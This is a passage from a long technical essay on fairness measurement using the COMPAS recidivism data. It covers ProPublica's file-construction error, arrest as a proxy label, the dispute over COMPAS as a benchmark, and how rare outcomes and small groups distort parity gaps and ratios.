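The parity gap is 21 points, more than four times the base-rate gap of 5 points. Nearly everyone will not commit a violent offence, so the selection rate depends mostly on the false positive rate. A cut-off of 5 flags about three times as many people as will commit a violent offence in the Black group, and about twice as many in the white group. About four in five flags are wrong. A model that predicted no violence for anyone would be right 89% of the time, against 70% for COMPAS, but it would identify none of the 736 people who committed a violent offence.

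### Judges, causes and arrests

An audit of scores can show how a tool distributed its predictions and how often recorded events matched them, but it reveals much less about how judges used the scores. Barenstein notes that it is unclear how far judges rely on the score when setting bail. He cites a study by Bo Cowgill that compared people on either side of the boundaries between score categories. Defendants who score 4 and 5 should be much alike, but the first is labeled "low" and the second "medium", and Cowgill found that crossing such a boundary had a noticeable effect. A parity gap in the scores may therefore carry over into detention, but the size of the gap in detention depends on which labels judges act on and what else they consider.

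Detention decisions can also change the label. Cowgill found that longer detention before trial affects whether people reoffend. If a high score leads to detention, and detention makes a later arrest more likely, the score will look more accurate than if nobody had used it.

Unequal error rates are also not evidence that race affects the scores. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, accept this criticism of earlier work and try to estimate the effect of race directly. Their first method gives more weight to people whose characteristics are rare in their group, so that the groups become comparable. The second compares matched individuals, and the third is a machine-learning method called a causal forest. In all three analyses, Black defendants receive scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people do.

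These estimates are more informative than a raw gap, but they are causal only if the recorded characteristics include every relevant difference between the groups. The result for Hispanic defendants is a reason for caution. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai find that Hispanic defendants score 5% to 9% higher than similar people, whereas in ProPublica's regression they were less likely than white defendants to get a higher score. Different comparison groups and controls may explain the conflict, but the answer evidently depends on which ones are used. The article also treats the Broward file as COMPAS's training data, but ProPublica assembled that file after the scores existed. As Barenstein notes, the data Northpointe used to develop the tool are not public.

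The finding is compatible with that of Flores and colleagues, because Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compare the scores of people with similar records, while Flores and colleagues compare the later arrests of people with similar scores. Both results could hold if COMPAS picks up real risk factors that are missing from the file, or if police are quicker to arrest Black people, which would raise both their scores and their later arrests.

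The confusion matrices cannot distinguish between these explanations, because every entry depends on arrests. Flores and colleagues write that differences in rearrest rates reflect "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system", but elsewhere they treat the differences as true differences in the likelihood of recidivism. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that there are reliable data on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes.

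## Checks of the COMPAS dataset: its labels, groups and errors

The COMPAS data do not have extreme label imbalance. In the best-known file, 45% of defendants have a positive label for two-year recidivism. Correcting a mistake in how ProPublica built the file lowers this share to 36%. Only violent recidivism is uncommon, at about 11%.

People who call the data imbalanced may mean one of two other features. One is the base-rate gap between Black and white defendants, which is 12 to 13 percentage points for two-year recidivism. The other is severe group imbalance, since one common version of the file has only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants.

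### Which file and which label

ProPublica's *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, the online repository for the investigation, includes a database and the analysis code. Most researchers use files that ProPublica exported from the database, and "the COMPAS dataset" can mean any of several of these files.

| File and label | People | Positive labels | Black defendants | White defendants | Base-rate gap |
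|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year recidivism, as published | 7,214 | 45.1% | 51.4% of 3,696 | 39.4% of 2,454 | 12.1 points |
| Two-year recidivism, corrected | 6,216 | 36.2% | 42.8% of 3,139 | 30.2% of 2,132 | 12.6 points |
| Two-year recidivism, filtered | 6,172 | 45.5% | 52.3% of 3,175 | 39.1% of 2,103 | 13.2 points |
| Violent recidivism | 6,454 | 11.4% | 13.9% of 3,178 | 9.1% of 2,265 | 4.8 points |

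The filtered file is a subset of the 7,214 people. ProPublica needed details of the original charge for its regressions, so it dropped defendants whose charge it could not match to the assessment. Responsibly's *Demo*, which reruns the analysis with an open-source fairness toolkit, gives the counts for every racial group in the filtered file. The criminologists' reanalysis used the 5,278 Black and white defendants in that file.

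The violent-recidivism figure is a share of 6,454 people, not of the 7,214. Berkeley D-Lab's *Chapter 4 Bias in the algorithm* reproduces the code ProPublica used to select them. It selects everyone with a new violent offence within 730 days, plus everyone ProPublica could follow for more than 730 days without one. Someone who committed only a burglary in that time therefore has a negative label. According to Barenstein, this group also includes people for whom ProPublica found no original case, though it had dropped them from the general file.

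ProPublica's ready-made violent file leaves out people whose new offences were all non-violent, instead of giving them a negative label. The regression on violent scores covers 4,020 people, of whom 652 (16.2%) are violent recidivists. A researcher who downloads this file will therefore overestimate how common violent reoffending was, and will train a model to separate violent reoffenders from people with no new offence.

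Even the 11% rate of violent recidivism is probably too high, because the violent table was built with the same mistake as the two-year file. If the mistake added the same proportion of recidivists to both, the true rate would be about 8%.

### Balanced between which groups?

Zhao and colleagues describe COMPAS as balanced in label and race, as do Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues (2025) in *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations*. Both papers contrast it with the Adult census data, where about 25% of people have the positive label (a high income) and 67% are men.

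Zhao and colleagues are right about the label, but the balance in race depends on who belongs to their "white" group. They call the other group "black". Their training and test sets add up to 6,172 people, the whole filtered file, and 51.4% of them are Black, which matches the share among all defendants in the file. Among Black and white defendants alone, the share would be 60%. The "white" group must therefore include everyone who is not Black, which means 2,103 white defendants and 894 others, most of them Hispanic.

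| Comparison in the filtered file | Size of second group | Base-rate gap | Parity gap of COMPAS at a cut-off of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white defendants | 2,103 | 13.2 points | 24.5 points |
| Black defendants and everyone else | 2,997 | 14.0 points | 26.8 points |

The regrouping adds less than a point to the base-rate gap, and so to the smallest possible joint error under exact parity. The effect is small because 36% of the 894 other defendants had a new arrest, close to the 39% of white defendants. (Zhao and colleagues report a gap of 12.9 points, because their base rates of 40.0% and 52.9% differ slightly from those in the file. The source of the difference is unclear.)

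Sahyouni and colleagues note that comparing Black defendants with everyone else, as studies often do, hides differences among the other groups. They still use this split to compare their method with earlier ones, then repeat the test with separate racial categories. Their list of categories in the data has no entry for white defendants, probably because their version of the file treats white as the default.

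With all six groups kept apart, the filtered file looks like this.

| Group | People | Two-year recidivism | Score of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,175 | 52% | 58% |
| White | 2,103 | 39% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 509 | 37% | 28% |
| Other | 343 | 36% | 20% |
| Asian | 31 | 26% | 23% |
| Native American | 11 | 45% | 73% |

Across all six groups, the parity gap would be 52 points, more than twice the gap between Black and white defendants. But the highest rate, 8 of 11 Native American defendants, would move by 9 points if one score changed, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 90%. *Exploring Equality* (2025) therefore restricts its racial comparison to Black and white defendants. That is sensible, but such studies can't show how COMPAS treats defendants of other races.

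### The 998 extra recidivists

ProPublica stopped collecting criminal records at the start of April 2016, so it could not have followed anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. None of those people belong in a two-year file, but ProPublica kept anyone who had either two years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years.

Suppose two people answered the questionnaire on 1 June 2014. One was arrested again that August, so the rule includes that person in the file as a recidivist. The other was not arrested again in the 22 months before ProPublica stopped collecting records. The rule leaves that person out because 22 months is less than two years.

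Barenstein found the mistake by plotting the number of defendants by assessment date. Of the people assessed in each quarter from January 2013 to March 2014, between 35% and 38% are recidivists. The share jumps to 99% in the next quarter and is 100% after that. All 998 people assessed after 1 April 2014 are recidivists. Removing them leaves 2,253 recidivists among 6,216 people, so the published file has 44% more recidivists than it should.

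| Measure | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year recidivism, all defendants | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Two-year recidivism, Black / white | 51% / 39% | 43% / 30% |
| False positive rate, Black / white | 45% / 23% | 45% / 23% |
| New arrests among those with a score of 5 or more, Black / white | 63% / 59% | 55% / 49% |
| No new arrest among those with a low score, Black / white | 65% / 71% | 73% / 78% |
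| Correct predictions by COMPAS | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct predictions if everyone gets a "no" | 54.9% | 63.8% |

The correction doesn't change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and it removes none of those. The overall false negative rate also stays at 37%, because the extra recidivists it removes had scores much like those of the others (62% of them scored 5 or more, against 63%). But the predictive value of a high score falls, because the people with high scores now include fewer recidivists and just as many non-recidivists.

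The mistake inflated both groups' base rates by about 9 points, so the gap between them barely changes. The lower bound on the joint error under parity is therefore almost the same in the two versions, at 12.1 and 12.6 points.

ProPublica's main complaint, that the false positive rates are unequal, holds just as well after the correction. Northpointe's defence becomes slightly weaker, because the difference in predictive value between Black and white defendants grows from 4 percentage points to about 6.

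However, one of ProPublica's supporting arguments fails in the corrected data. ProPublica had told Northpointe that COMPAS flagged fewer white defendants than were later rearrested, but the tool flags about 32% of white defendants, and 30% were rearrested. For Black defendants, the figures are about 57% and 43%. COMPAS flags more people than were rearrested in both groups, but the excess is much larger among Black defendants.

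COMPAS also looks less useful at this cut-off after the correction, judged by accuracy alone. Its accuracy advantage over a model that predicts "no" for everyone falls from 10 percentage points in the published file to 2 in the corrected file.

Barenstein checked the corrected rate in two other ways, and both support a figure in the mid-30s. Survival analysis, which can include people with incomplete follow-up, puts two-year recidivism at 34% in the full data of 10,331 people, compared with 46% in the published file and 37% in the corrected one. Moving the last assessment date back to mid-January 2014, to allow for time that defendants spent in prison, gives 36.3%.

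Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the mistake when they criticised ProPublica. Responsibly documents the either-or rule in its notes on the filtered file. That file's recidivism rate of 45.5% suggests that filtering does not remove the problem. According to Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*, ProPublica has not updated the data since 2017, two years before Barenstein's paper. Anyone who downloads the two-year file therefore has to remove the 998 people themselves.

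Barenstein lists several smaller faults:

- ProPublica left out the last 756 people in its numbered list for no apparent reason.
- There are unusually few assessments in June and July 2013, apparently because of a gap in the county's own data.
- 688 people had more than one assessment, and it is unclear how ProPublica chose between them.
- ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016, so some defendants were up to two years younger at their assessment than the file shows.

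The wrong ages could matter to anyone who trains a new model on the data, because age is one of the strongest predictors of a high score.

### Arrest as a stand-in for reoffending

Even in a corrected file, the label records a new arrest, not a new offence. Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that errors in arrest records are related to race because policing varies by place. The same errors affect models' inputs, since the number of past arrests is a standard predictor of future ones. A man from a heavily policed neighbourhood may have three past arrests for trivial things, while the same record would be a worse sign for someone the police rarely stop.

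The earlier examples of unequal policing involved a single kind of crime. With two kinds, groups that behave identically can have a gap in recorded offending in either direction. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each. In each group, 400 people commit one drug offence within two years, 100 commit one assault, and the other 500 commit none. Police patrol group 0's neighbourhoods more heavily, so they discover more of its drug offences. But people there trust the police less and are less willing to help with investigations, so fewer of the group's assaults lead to an arrest.

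| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 500 |
| Arrests for the 400 drug offences | 300 | 200 |
| Arrests for the 100 assaults | 50 | 70 |
| Base rate, any new arrest | 35% | 27% |
| Base rate, new arrest for violence | 5% | 7% |

The recorded base-rate gap is 8 points for any arrest and 2 points in the *opposite* direction for violence.

Equalized odds can also mislead here. Suppose a model perfectly predicts reoffending. An auditor who has only the arrest records will count every reoffender the police missed as a false positive. There are 150 of these in group 0 and 230 in group 1, so the model appears to have false positive rates of 23% and 32%. The auditor would conclude that the model is biased against group 1.

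Some evidence supports the assumption that the direction of the bias can differ between crimes. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police agencies in 16 US states reported to the FBI from 2007 to 2016. Florida was not among the states. Each incident had one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white.

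| Offence | Arrests, white offenders | Arrests, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

White offenders were more likely to face arrest, especially for robbery and assault. Much of the difference comes from where people live. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in the Nashville area, where 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee incidents with a Black offender. Comparing offenders within the same state reduces the average difference to 6 percentage points for assaults and 11 for robbery.

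Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. The data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. A regression that included many other details of each incident also left the effect of race unclear, because the estimated effect changed in size and even direction with the mix of cases.

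Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for. ProPublica left out traffic tickets, but its general recidivism label includes drug offences. Unequal policing therefore probably widens the recorded racial gap in two-year recidivism, though nobody can tell from the dataset by how much.

The violent label, by contrast, may understate the gap between Black and white defendants. ProPublica's definition covers murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. If Broward County resembled the 16 states, arrests would miss a larger share of Black violent reoffenders than of white ones, and the recorded gap of 4.8 points would be too small. The scale that Yeom and Tschantz proposed does not allow for this, because it assumes that the real gap lies between zero and the recorded one.

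Researchers disagree about how much of the recorded difference reflects a difference in offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. Fogliato and colleagues review studies of violent crime that suggest otherwise, because the racial make-up of the offenders victims describe roughly matches that of the people arrested. They add that this match does not make arrest a reliable label, since the chance of arrest still varies greatly with the place and the offence. It is safest to treat the recorded base-rate gap in Broward County as a difference in arrests, whose relation to behaviour is uncertain in both size and direction.

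### Race coding, follow-up and missing outcomes

The race of each defendant comes from the sheriff's office, and Criminal Justice Datasheets could not establish whether defendants reported their own race or an officer assigned it. Bao and colleagues object that the categories treat Hispanic as a race, when it is usually an ethnicity that people of any race can have, and that there is no category for Pacific Islanders. They cite a study of criminal justice records in which officers' racial designations were inconsistent for everyone except people they had recorded as Black.

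If the same is true in Broward County, the dataset doesn't reliably distinguish white defendants from Hispanic ones. This probably has little effect on the gap between Black and white defendants, since the recorded recidivism rates of white and Hispanic defendants differ by only 2 percentage points. It would matter more in a study of how COMPAS scores Hispanic defendants.

The two-year follow-up period is another problem. Broward County mainly used the score to decide whom to release before trial, and Bao and colleagues note that US courts accept few reasons for pretrial detention other than preventing flight and violent crime. The two-year window includes arrests made long after the original case had closed. ProPublica had good reason to choose it, because Northpointe's guide says the score is meant to predict a new offence within two years. The window therefore suits an audit of the score,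 but not a study of whether judges released the right people.

The data also lack outcomes for people who spent most of the period in custody. ProPublica partly addressed this by subtracting time in custody and keeping non-recidivists only if they had been free for two years, but this removes people with long sentences. Barenstein's chart shows that even among non-recidivists assessed in 2013, around one in ten had been free for less than two years by April 2016. Among those assessed in late March 2014, about three in ten had.

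The base rates therefore describe people whom the courts released, or released fairly soon. If judges detained risky defendants more often in one group than in the other, the recorded gap in base rates would differ from the gap if everyone had been released. Bao and colleagues mention methods for estimating the missing outcomes, but those methods rely on assumptions about how judges decide that can't be confirmed from the file alone.

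The arrest records come from Broward County, so a defendant who committed a new offence in another county or state appears as a non-recidivist. Barenstein adds that he does not know how the records account for people who moved away or died.

### The dispute over COMPAS as a benchmark

A benchmark is a dataset on which researchers compare their methods. Bao and colleagues argue that COMPAS is a poor benchmark, and that good results on it are weak evidence that a method would make courts fairer.

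Their first reason is that the label is faulty. A method that equalizes error rates in the file equalizes errors in predicting arrest, which may leave errors in predicting behaviour unequal. Their second reason is that a score does not determine the decision. Many judges ignore risk scores, and some studies suggest that judges depart from the scores more often for Black defendants. Local officials also decide what each score should lead to. The guidelines for another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, advise against using it to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, recommended detention for people with the highest score.

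Bao and colleagues also object that reusing the data can mean accepting values that nobody has examined. Researchers who test a "fairer" way to predict rearrest, for example, assume that courts should detain people based on such predictions. Bao and colleagues question whether any benchmark for a system like criminal justice can be beneficial and ethical.

Using the file also raises a privacy objection, because it contains the names and criminal histories of thousands of people who did not agree to this use. ProPublica took the information from public records for an investigation in the public interest, which is a stronger justification than a machine-learning researcher usually has.

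The usual argument for continuing to use COMPAS is that a new method is easier to judge if it runs on the same data as the old ones. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) gives other reasons why people keep using datasets they know to be harmful, such as habit and easy access. Comparability is useful, but a ranking of methods on COMPAS may reflect how well each one fits the quirks of a single county's arrest records.

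The data are easier to defend when the research question is about COMPAS itself, since nobody could have audited Broward County's scores without them. They also illustrate the conflicts between fairness criteria well, since those conflicts follow from arithmetic and hold for any label. They are hardest to defend when researchers train a new model on them, reduce the model's parity gap and conclude that bail or sentencing would be fairer.

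Researchers still use the COMPAS data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls COMPAS the most extensively studied case in algorithmic fairness. Some recent papers include a warning. Sahyouni and colleagues acknowledge the heavy criticism of the data and say they use it only for comparison with previous work. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (2026), which studies advice on how a person could get a different decision from a model, calls the label contested and historically biased. Its released copy of the data has only 14 fields and leaves out names, birth dates and case numbers.

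Other researchers alter the data. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people to make parole decisions about profiles based on the file. They copied each criminal history, together with its outcome, across Black and white men and women, so that every group had the same base rate. This is a good way to study the participants' bias separately from the bias in the records, but the outcomes still depend on whom the police arrested. Unlike the usual label, theirs counts a new offence at any time before April 2016. In the published file of 7,214 people, that raises the positive share from 45% to 48%.

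Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's data differ even more. Their file has 60,789 rows, split equally between the scores for reoffending, violence and failure to appear, so each assessment takes up about three rows. Nearly a third of the rows come from probation rather than pretrial screening. Their label is a COMPAS score of 5 or more, so their models predict the tool's output rather than a new arrest. That probably explains how one model reaches 86% accuracy, while COMPAS predicts new arrests correctly only 65% of the time.

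Another option is to rely less on COMPAS. Narla uses it in only one of eight evaluations and takes the data for three others from FairGround, a 2025 collection built to move fairness research beyond the same few datasets.

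## Simulations and resampled data: what rare outcomes do to the parity gap

Violent recidivism is the only uncommon label in the COMPAS data, at about 11%. A model that flags nobody is right about 89% of the time, but it misses every violent reoffender. Its selection rate is zero in every group, so its parity gap is zero.

### How a model comes to flag nobody

A classifier can learn to give every record the same label without anyone intending it. In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) trained standard classifiers on a million synthetic bank records, 1.1% of them fraudulent. The support vector machine marked every record in the test data as honest. It was 99% accurate but found no fraud, and its parity ratio was undefined because the selection rate was zero in both groups. On two other datasets, with fraud rates of 6% and 8%, the support vector machine and a logistic regression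 both did the same.

This happens because a model usually assigns a positive label only when the predicted probability exceeds 50%, and hardly anyone exceeds that cut-off when the outcome is rare. The model may still rank people well. For example, if the riskiest defendants have a 40% chance of a violent offence and everyone else has a 5% chance, a model that predicts these probabilities exactly ranks defendants correctly but flags nobody.

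A useless model can then score well on both accuracy and parity, so a plot of one against the other is misleading. For violent recidivism, the COMPAS violence score has an accuracy of 70% and a parity gap of 21 points between Black and white defendants at a cut-off of 5. Suppose a court ignored half of the flags at random. The gap would shrink to about 11 points and accuracy would rise to about 79%, so the plot would show an improvement on both axes. But the remaining flags would identify only 31% of Black violent reoffenders instead of 62%, and 19% of white ones instead of 37%. The same thing happens whenever more than half of a model's flags are wrong, because dropping a flag at random is then more likely to remove an error than to add one.

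### Low base rates: the difference and the ratio disagree

Base rates cannot be negative, so the gap between two of them is at most the higher one. The lower bound on the joint error under parity therefore shrinks as the outcome gets rarer.

| Base rates | Parity gap of a perfect predictor | Parity ratio of a perfect predictor | Joint error of a model that flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 25 points | 0.5 | 75 points |
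| 10% and 5% | 5 points | 0.5 | 15 points |
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 0.5 | 3 points |

The smallest possible joint error under parity equals the gap in the second column. In the last row this error looks very small, but it is much larger as a share of the people with a positive label. If each group has 10,000 people, 200 in group 0 and 100 in group 1 have a positive label. A developer who knows all the outcomes and selects 1% of each group misses half of the positives in group 0. If the developer selects 2% of each group instead, half of the flags in group 1 are wrong. Both choices produce 100 errors among 20,000 people, an error rate of 0.5%.

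The perfect predictor in the last row also passes under one form of the parity measure and fails under the other. Its gap of one point is well within the common 10-point standard, but its ratio of 0.5 is well below the 0.8 benchmark. If a flag leads to detention, the gap means ten more detentions per 1,000 people in group 0 than in group 1, and the ratio means that members of group 0 are twice as likely to be detained.

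Narla found the same disagreement between the gap and the ratio in real lending data. One model of Lending Club loans flagged fewer than 4% of borrowers in any income quartile as likely to default, and the gap was only 2.4 points. But it flagged the poorest quartile 2.8 times as often as the richest, while the poorest defaulted only 1.4 times as often. Narla then set a separate cut-off for each quartile to equalize the selection rates. The ratio fell to 0.97, but the model then flagged about 40% of every quartile, twice the actual default rate.

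In Narla's farm-loan data, where 5% of loans defaulted, the same procedure moved the ratio between partnerships and corporations from 0.65 to 1.04. But the gap across all business types grew from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, because the share of loans flagged rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. The procedure also used a different accuracy measure, which gives defaults as much total weight as repayments, so the push for parity may not be the only reason for the extra flags.

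### Strict cut-offs and small counts

A strict cut-off has much the same effect as a rare outcome. Suppose risk scores in two groups follow bell curves of the same shape, but the average is 0.3 standard deviations higher in group 0.

| Cut-off | Selection rate, group 0 | Selection rate, group 1 | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's average | 62% | 50% | 12 points | 0.81 |
| 1 standard deviation higher | 24% | 16% | 8 points | 0.66 |
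| 2 standard deviations higher | 4.5% | 2.3% | 2.2 points | 0.51 |
| 3 standard deviations higher | 0.35% | 0.14% | 0.2 points | 0.39 |

With limits of 10 points for the gap and 0.8 for the ratio, the most lenient cut-off fails on the gap and passes on the ratio, while all the stricter ones pass on the gap and fail on the ratio. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) calls this dependence on the cut-off a fundamental drawback of the measure, and adds that a gap of zero does not guarantee that the underlying scores are independent of group. That is a good reason to compare models at several cut-offs. If a court has already fixed its cut-off, though, defendants experience the gap at that cut-off.

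Few flags also mean a lot of random error. Suppose an auditor samples 500 people from each group, and the model flags 10 of them in group 0 and 5 in group 1. The gap is one point, with a standard error of

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 500) = 0.0077

The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.5 to 2.5 points. For the ratio of 0.5, the usual calculation on a logarithmic scale gives an interval from 0.17 to 1.45. Both intervals are approximations, and they are rough with so few flags. The auditor can be confident that the gap is below 10 points, but cannot tell which group the model flags more often. If the rates stayed at 2% and 1%, the interval for the gap would exclude zero with about 1,100 people per group, and the interval for the ratio would lie wholly below 0.8 with about 2,600.

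Error rates among people with a positive label are even noisier. If the base rates are also 2% and 1%, the sample contains 10 such people in group 0 and 5 in group 1. A model that correctly identifies 6 of the 10 and 3 of the 5 has a true positive rate of 60% in both groups, but the margin of error on the difference is about 53 points.

Random error also makes disparities look larger than they are. Suppose the true selection rate is 2% in both groups. Samples of 500 people from each group will seldom contain the same number of selected people, so the measured gap averages 0.7 percentage points instead of zero, and the measured ratio of the lower rate to the higher falls below 0.8 about six times in ten. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) finds this upward bias in many summaries that auditors use to compare a model's performance across groups. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly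 resampling the data, often miss the true disparity because they are built around an estimate that is too high.

Narla's test data for COMPAS, drawn from the filtered file of 6,172 people, include seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One model for predicting recidivism had a parity gap of 86 percentage points across the six racial groups, but only 36 among groups with at least 30 test records. The larger gap is exactly six sevenths, so it probably comes from the predictions for those eight people alone.

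A small group also makes it harder to predict the gap among new people from the gap in the training data. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) derives a bound on the difference between these two gaps that includes the term 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. For 1,000 people, the term is 0.004 if the groups are equal in size and 0.020 if they have 950 and 50 members.

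### What recall, precision and balanced error rate add

Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. The balanced error rate is the average of the false positive rate and the false negative rate, so people with positive labels have the same total weight as people with negative labels, however few they are. A model that flags nobody has a recall of zero, an undefined precision and a balanced error rate of 50%, the same as a coin toss.

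The COMPAS violence score has a balanced error rate of 38% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants. That is better than a model that flags nobody, although the score is less accurate than such a model. But a model can have a low balanced error rate and still have low precision, meaning that most of its flags are false alarms. If 1% of people have a positive label, a model with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% has a balanced error rate of 15% but a precision of only 7%, so 93% of its flags are wrong.

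These measures are most useful when an auditor reports them for each group. When a label is rare, selection rates depend mostly on false positive rates. The violence score's parity gap of 21.2 points is therefore close to the 19.6-point difference in its false positive rates, and it provides very little information about whether the score identifies people who later commit violent offenses.

### Six measures and 553 million confusion matrices

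Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, studied how fairness measures behave as labels or groups become rarer, without relying on a particular dataset. They generated every possible way to distribute 56 people over the eight cells of two groups' confusion matrices, 553,270,671 in all. For each one, they calculated the difference between the groups in selection rate, accuracy, true positive rate, false positive rate, precision and the share of negative predictions that are correct. They then compared the results as the share of positive labels and the share of people in one group each varied from 1 in 28 to 27 in 28.

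The difference in selection rates (statistical parity) and the difference in accuracy were the two most stable measures. When labels become rare, the distribution of the parity difference changes somewhat, but the difference can still take many values, and its chance of being exactly zero hardly changes. It is undefined only when a group has no members.

The difference in true positive rates is much less stable when positive labels are rare. If only two of the 56 people have a positive label, one in each group, each group's true positive rate must be zero or 100%. The difference is then zero in half of the possible outcomes, however good the model is. The two measures based on whether predictions are correct, one of which is precision, were the least stable.

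The method treats every confusion matrix as equally likely, even those of models that misclassify nearly everyone. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and that such a small total may exaggerate how often measures are undefined or exactly zero.

They therefore also trained six kinds of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult census data, where the label is a high income and the groups are women and men. They varied the share of positive labels from 1% to 99% and used 50 random splits into training and test data each time. Statistical parity and the difference in accuracy were again the most stable measures. Changing the share of women had little effect on any measure, but recall depended heavily on how common the label was.

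| Share of positive labels | Logistic regression | Random forest | Decision tree | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3% | 30% | 86% |
| 10% | 19% | 30% | 41% | 28% |
| 50% | 74% | 83% | 77% | 34% |

These figures make the stability of statistical parity less reassuring. When high earners made up 1% of the sample, logistic regression and the random forest found almost none of them, and a model that flags hardly anyone has a gap near zero in any sample. Naive Bayes found most of them, but only about 1% of its flags were right, hardly better than chance. Each sample at that level had only 11 high earners, about four of them in the test data.

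Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that statistical parity is among the most reliable measures for imbalanced data. That is reasonable if "reliable" means numerically well behaved, but much of the measure's stability comes from ignoring the labels. The experiment also gave women and men the same base rate in every sample. This isolates the effect of rarity but leaves out unequal base rates, where parity conflicts with accuracy.

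### Rare labels in a small group

In Yalcin and colleagues' bank data, both the label and the group are imbalanced. Only 4.3% of the records belong to customers aged 50 or over, and 1,332 of the 900,000 training records are fraud cases from that group. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) explains that a classifier fits the boundary between "yes" and "no" mainly to the larger categories of people, so the boundary can cut through the smaller group's positive cases and lower that group's true positive rate. A low base rate and a small group can each have this effect, even in large samples.

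Yalcin and colleagues compared four versions of the training data: the original proportions, equal numbers of older and younger customers, equal numbers of fraudulent and honest records, and both kinds of balance at once. When they balanced only the age groups, most models still flagged nobody. Balancing the labels did make the models flag people. A model built on fair representations, the kind of features that Zhao and Gordon analysed, then found 57% of the fraud, but only 2% of its flags were correct. It flagged older customers 1.18 times as often as younger ones.

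The ordinary classifiers appear to do much better after balancing. Logistic regression, for example, has a precision, recall and accuracy of 76% each. These figures evidently come from balanced test data, because with 1.1% fraud the same recall and accuracy would mean a precision of about 3%. Balanced training also inflates risk scores. Raising the fraud rate in the training data from 1.1% to 50% multiplies the odds of fraud by about 90, so a well-fitted model would give a customer with a real risk of 10% a score of about 91%.

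Yalcin and colleagues propose a compromise between the original proportions and full balance. Their method adjusts the share of each group, the share of each label and the difference between the groups' base rates. It then searches for the settings that bring the parity ratio closest to 1 while keeping predictions accurate. It uses an accuracy measure on which a model can't score well by ignoring the rare label.

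On a test set of about 1,000 records, the five resulting models had ratios between 0.93 and 1.01. On 100,000 records with the original proportions, the ratios were between 0.51 and 0.78, all below the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that the paper treats as acceptable. The paper calls the deterioration expected and acceptable, but the near-perfect ratios were probably partly luck, since the smaller test set had only about 11 cases of fraud. The method did turn useless models into weak detectors, the best of which found 22% of the fraud with a precision of 17%.

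A ratio of 1 is also a questionable target for these data. The fraud rate in the training records is 3.5% among older customers and 1.0% among younger ones, so a perfect detector would have a ratio of about 3.5. By the paper's definition, however, the final models flagged older customers less often than younger ones.

### One and a half million cases from Wisconsin

With enough data, researchers can vary one factor at a time and still have many people in every group. *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Goel and Ash, 2022) did this with 1,476,967 criminal cases from Wisconsin that ended in conviction between 2000 and 2018. *WCLD* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2023) later released the data for academic research. The main label, a recorded new offence within two years of the judgment, is positive in 42% of cases with a known outcome. Like the main COMPAS file, these data therefore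 don't test rare labels.

Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model, which combines many decision trees. The inputs were age, sex, type of offence and criminal history, but not race.

| Group | Cases | Two-year recidivism | Selection rate, boosted trees | Selection rate, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 964,922 | 40% | 33% | 24% |
| Black | 333,036 | 46% | 37% | 26% |
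| Hispanic | 101,607 | 39% | 29% | 20% |
| Native American | 63,862 | 56% | 48% | 38% |
| Asian | 13,540 | 38% | 33% | 22% |

The base rates of Black and white defendants differ by 6 points. The parity gap between them is 5 points for the boosted trees and 3 for the logistic regression, both far below the 24 points for COMPAS in Broward County. The largest parity gap is between Native American and Hispanic defendants, at 18 or 19 points depending on the model. The COMPAS file has only 11 Native American defendants, too few to measure this gap reliably.

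To test the effect of group sizes and base rates, Li and colleagues set aside 20% of the cases and randomly deleted others from the remainder to create five kinds of training data:

- about a third as many white cases as Black ones;
- equal numbers of Black and white cases;
- equal base rates, after deleting Black recidivists;
- a base-rate gap of 12 points instead of 6, after deleting white recidivists;
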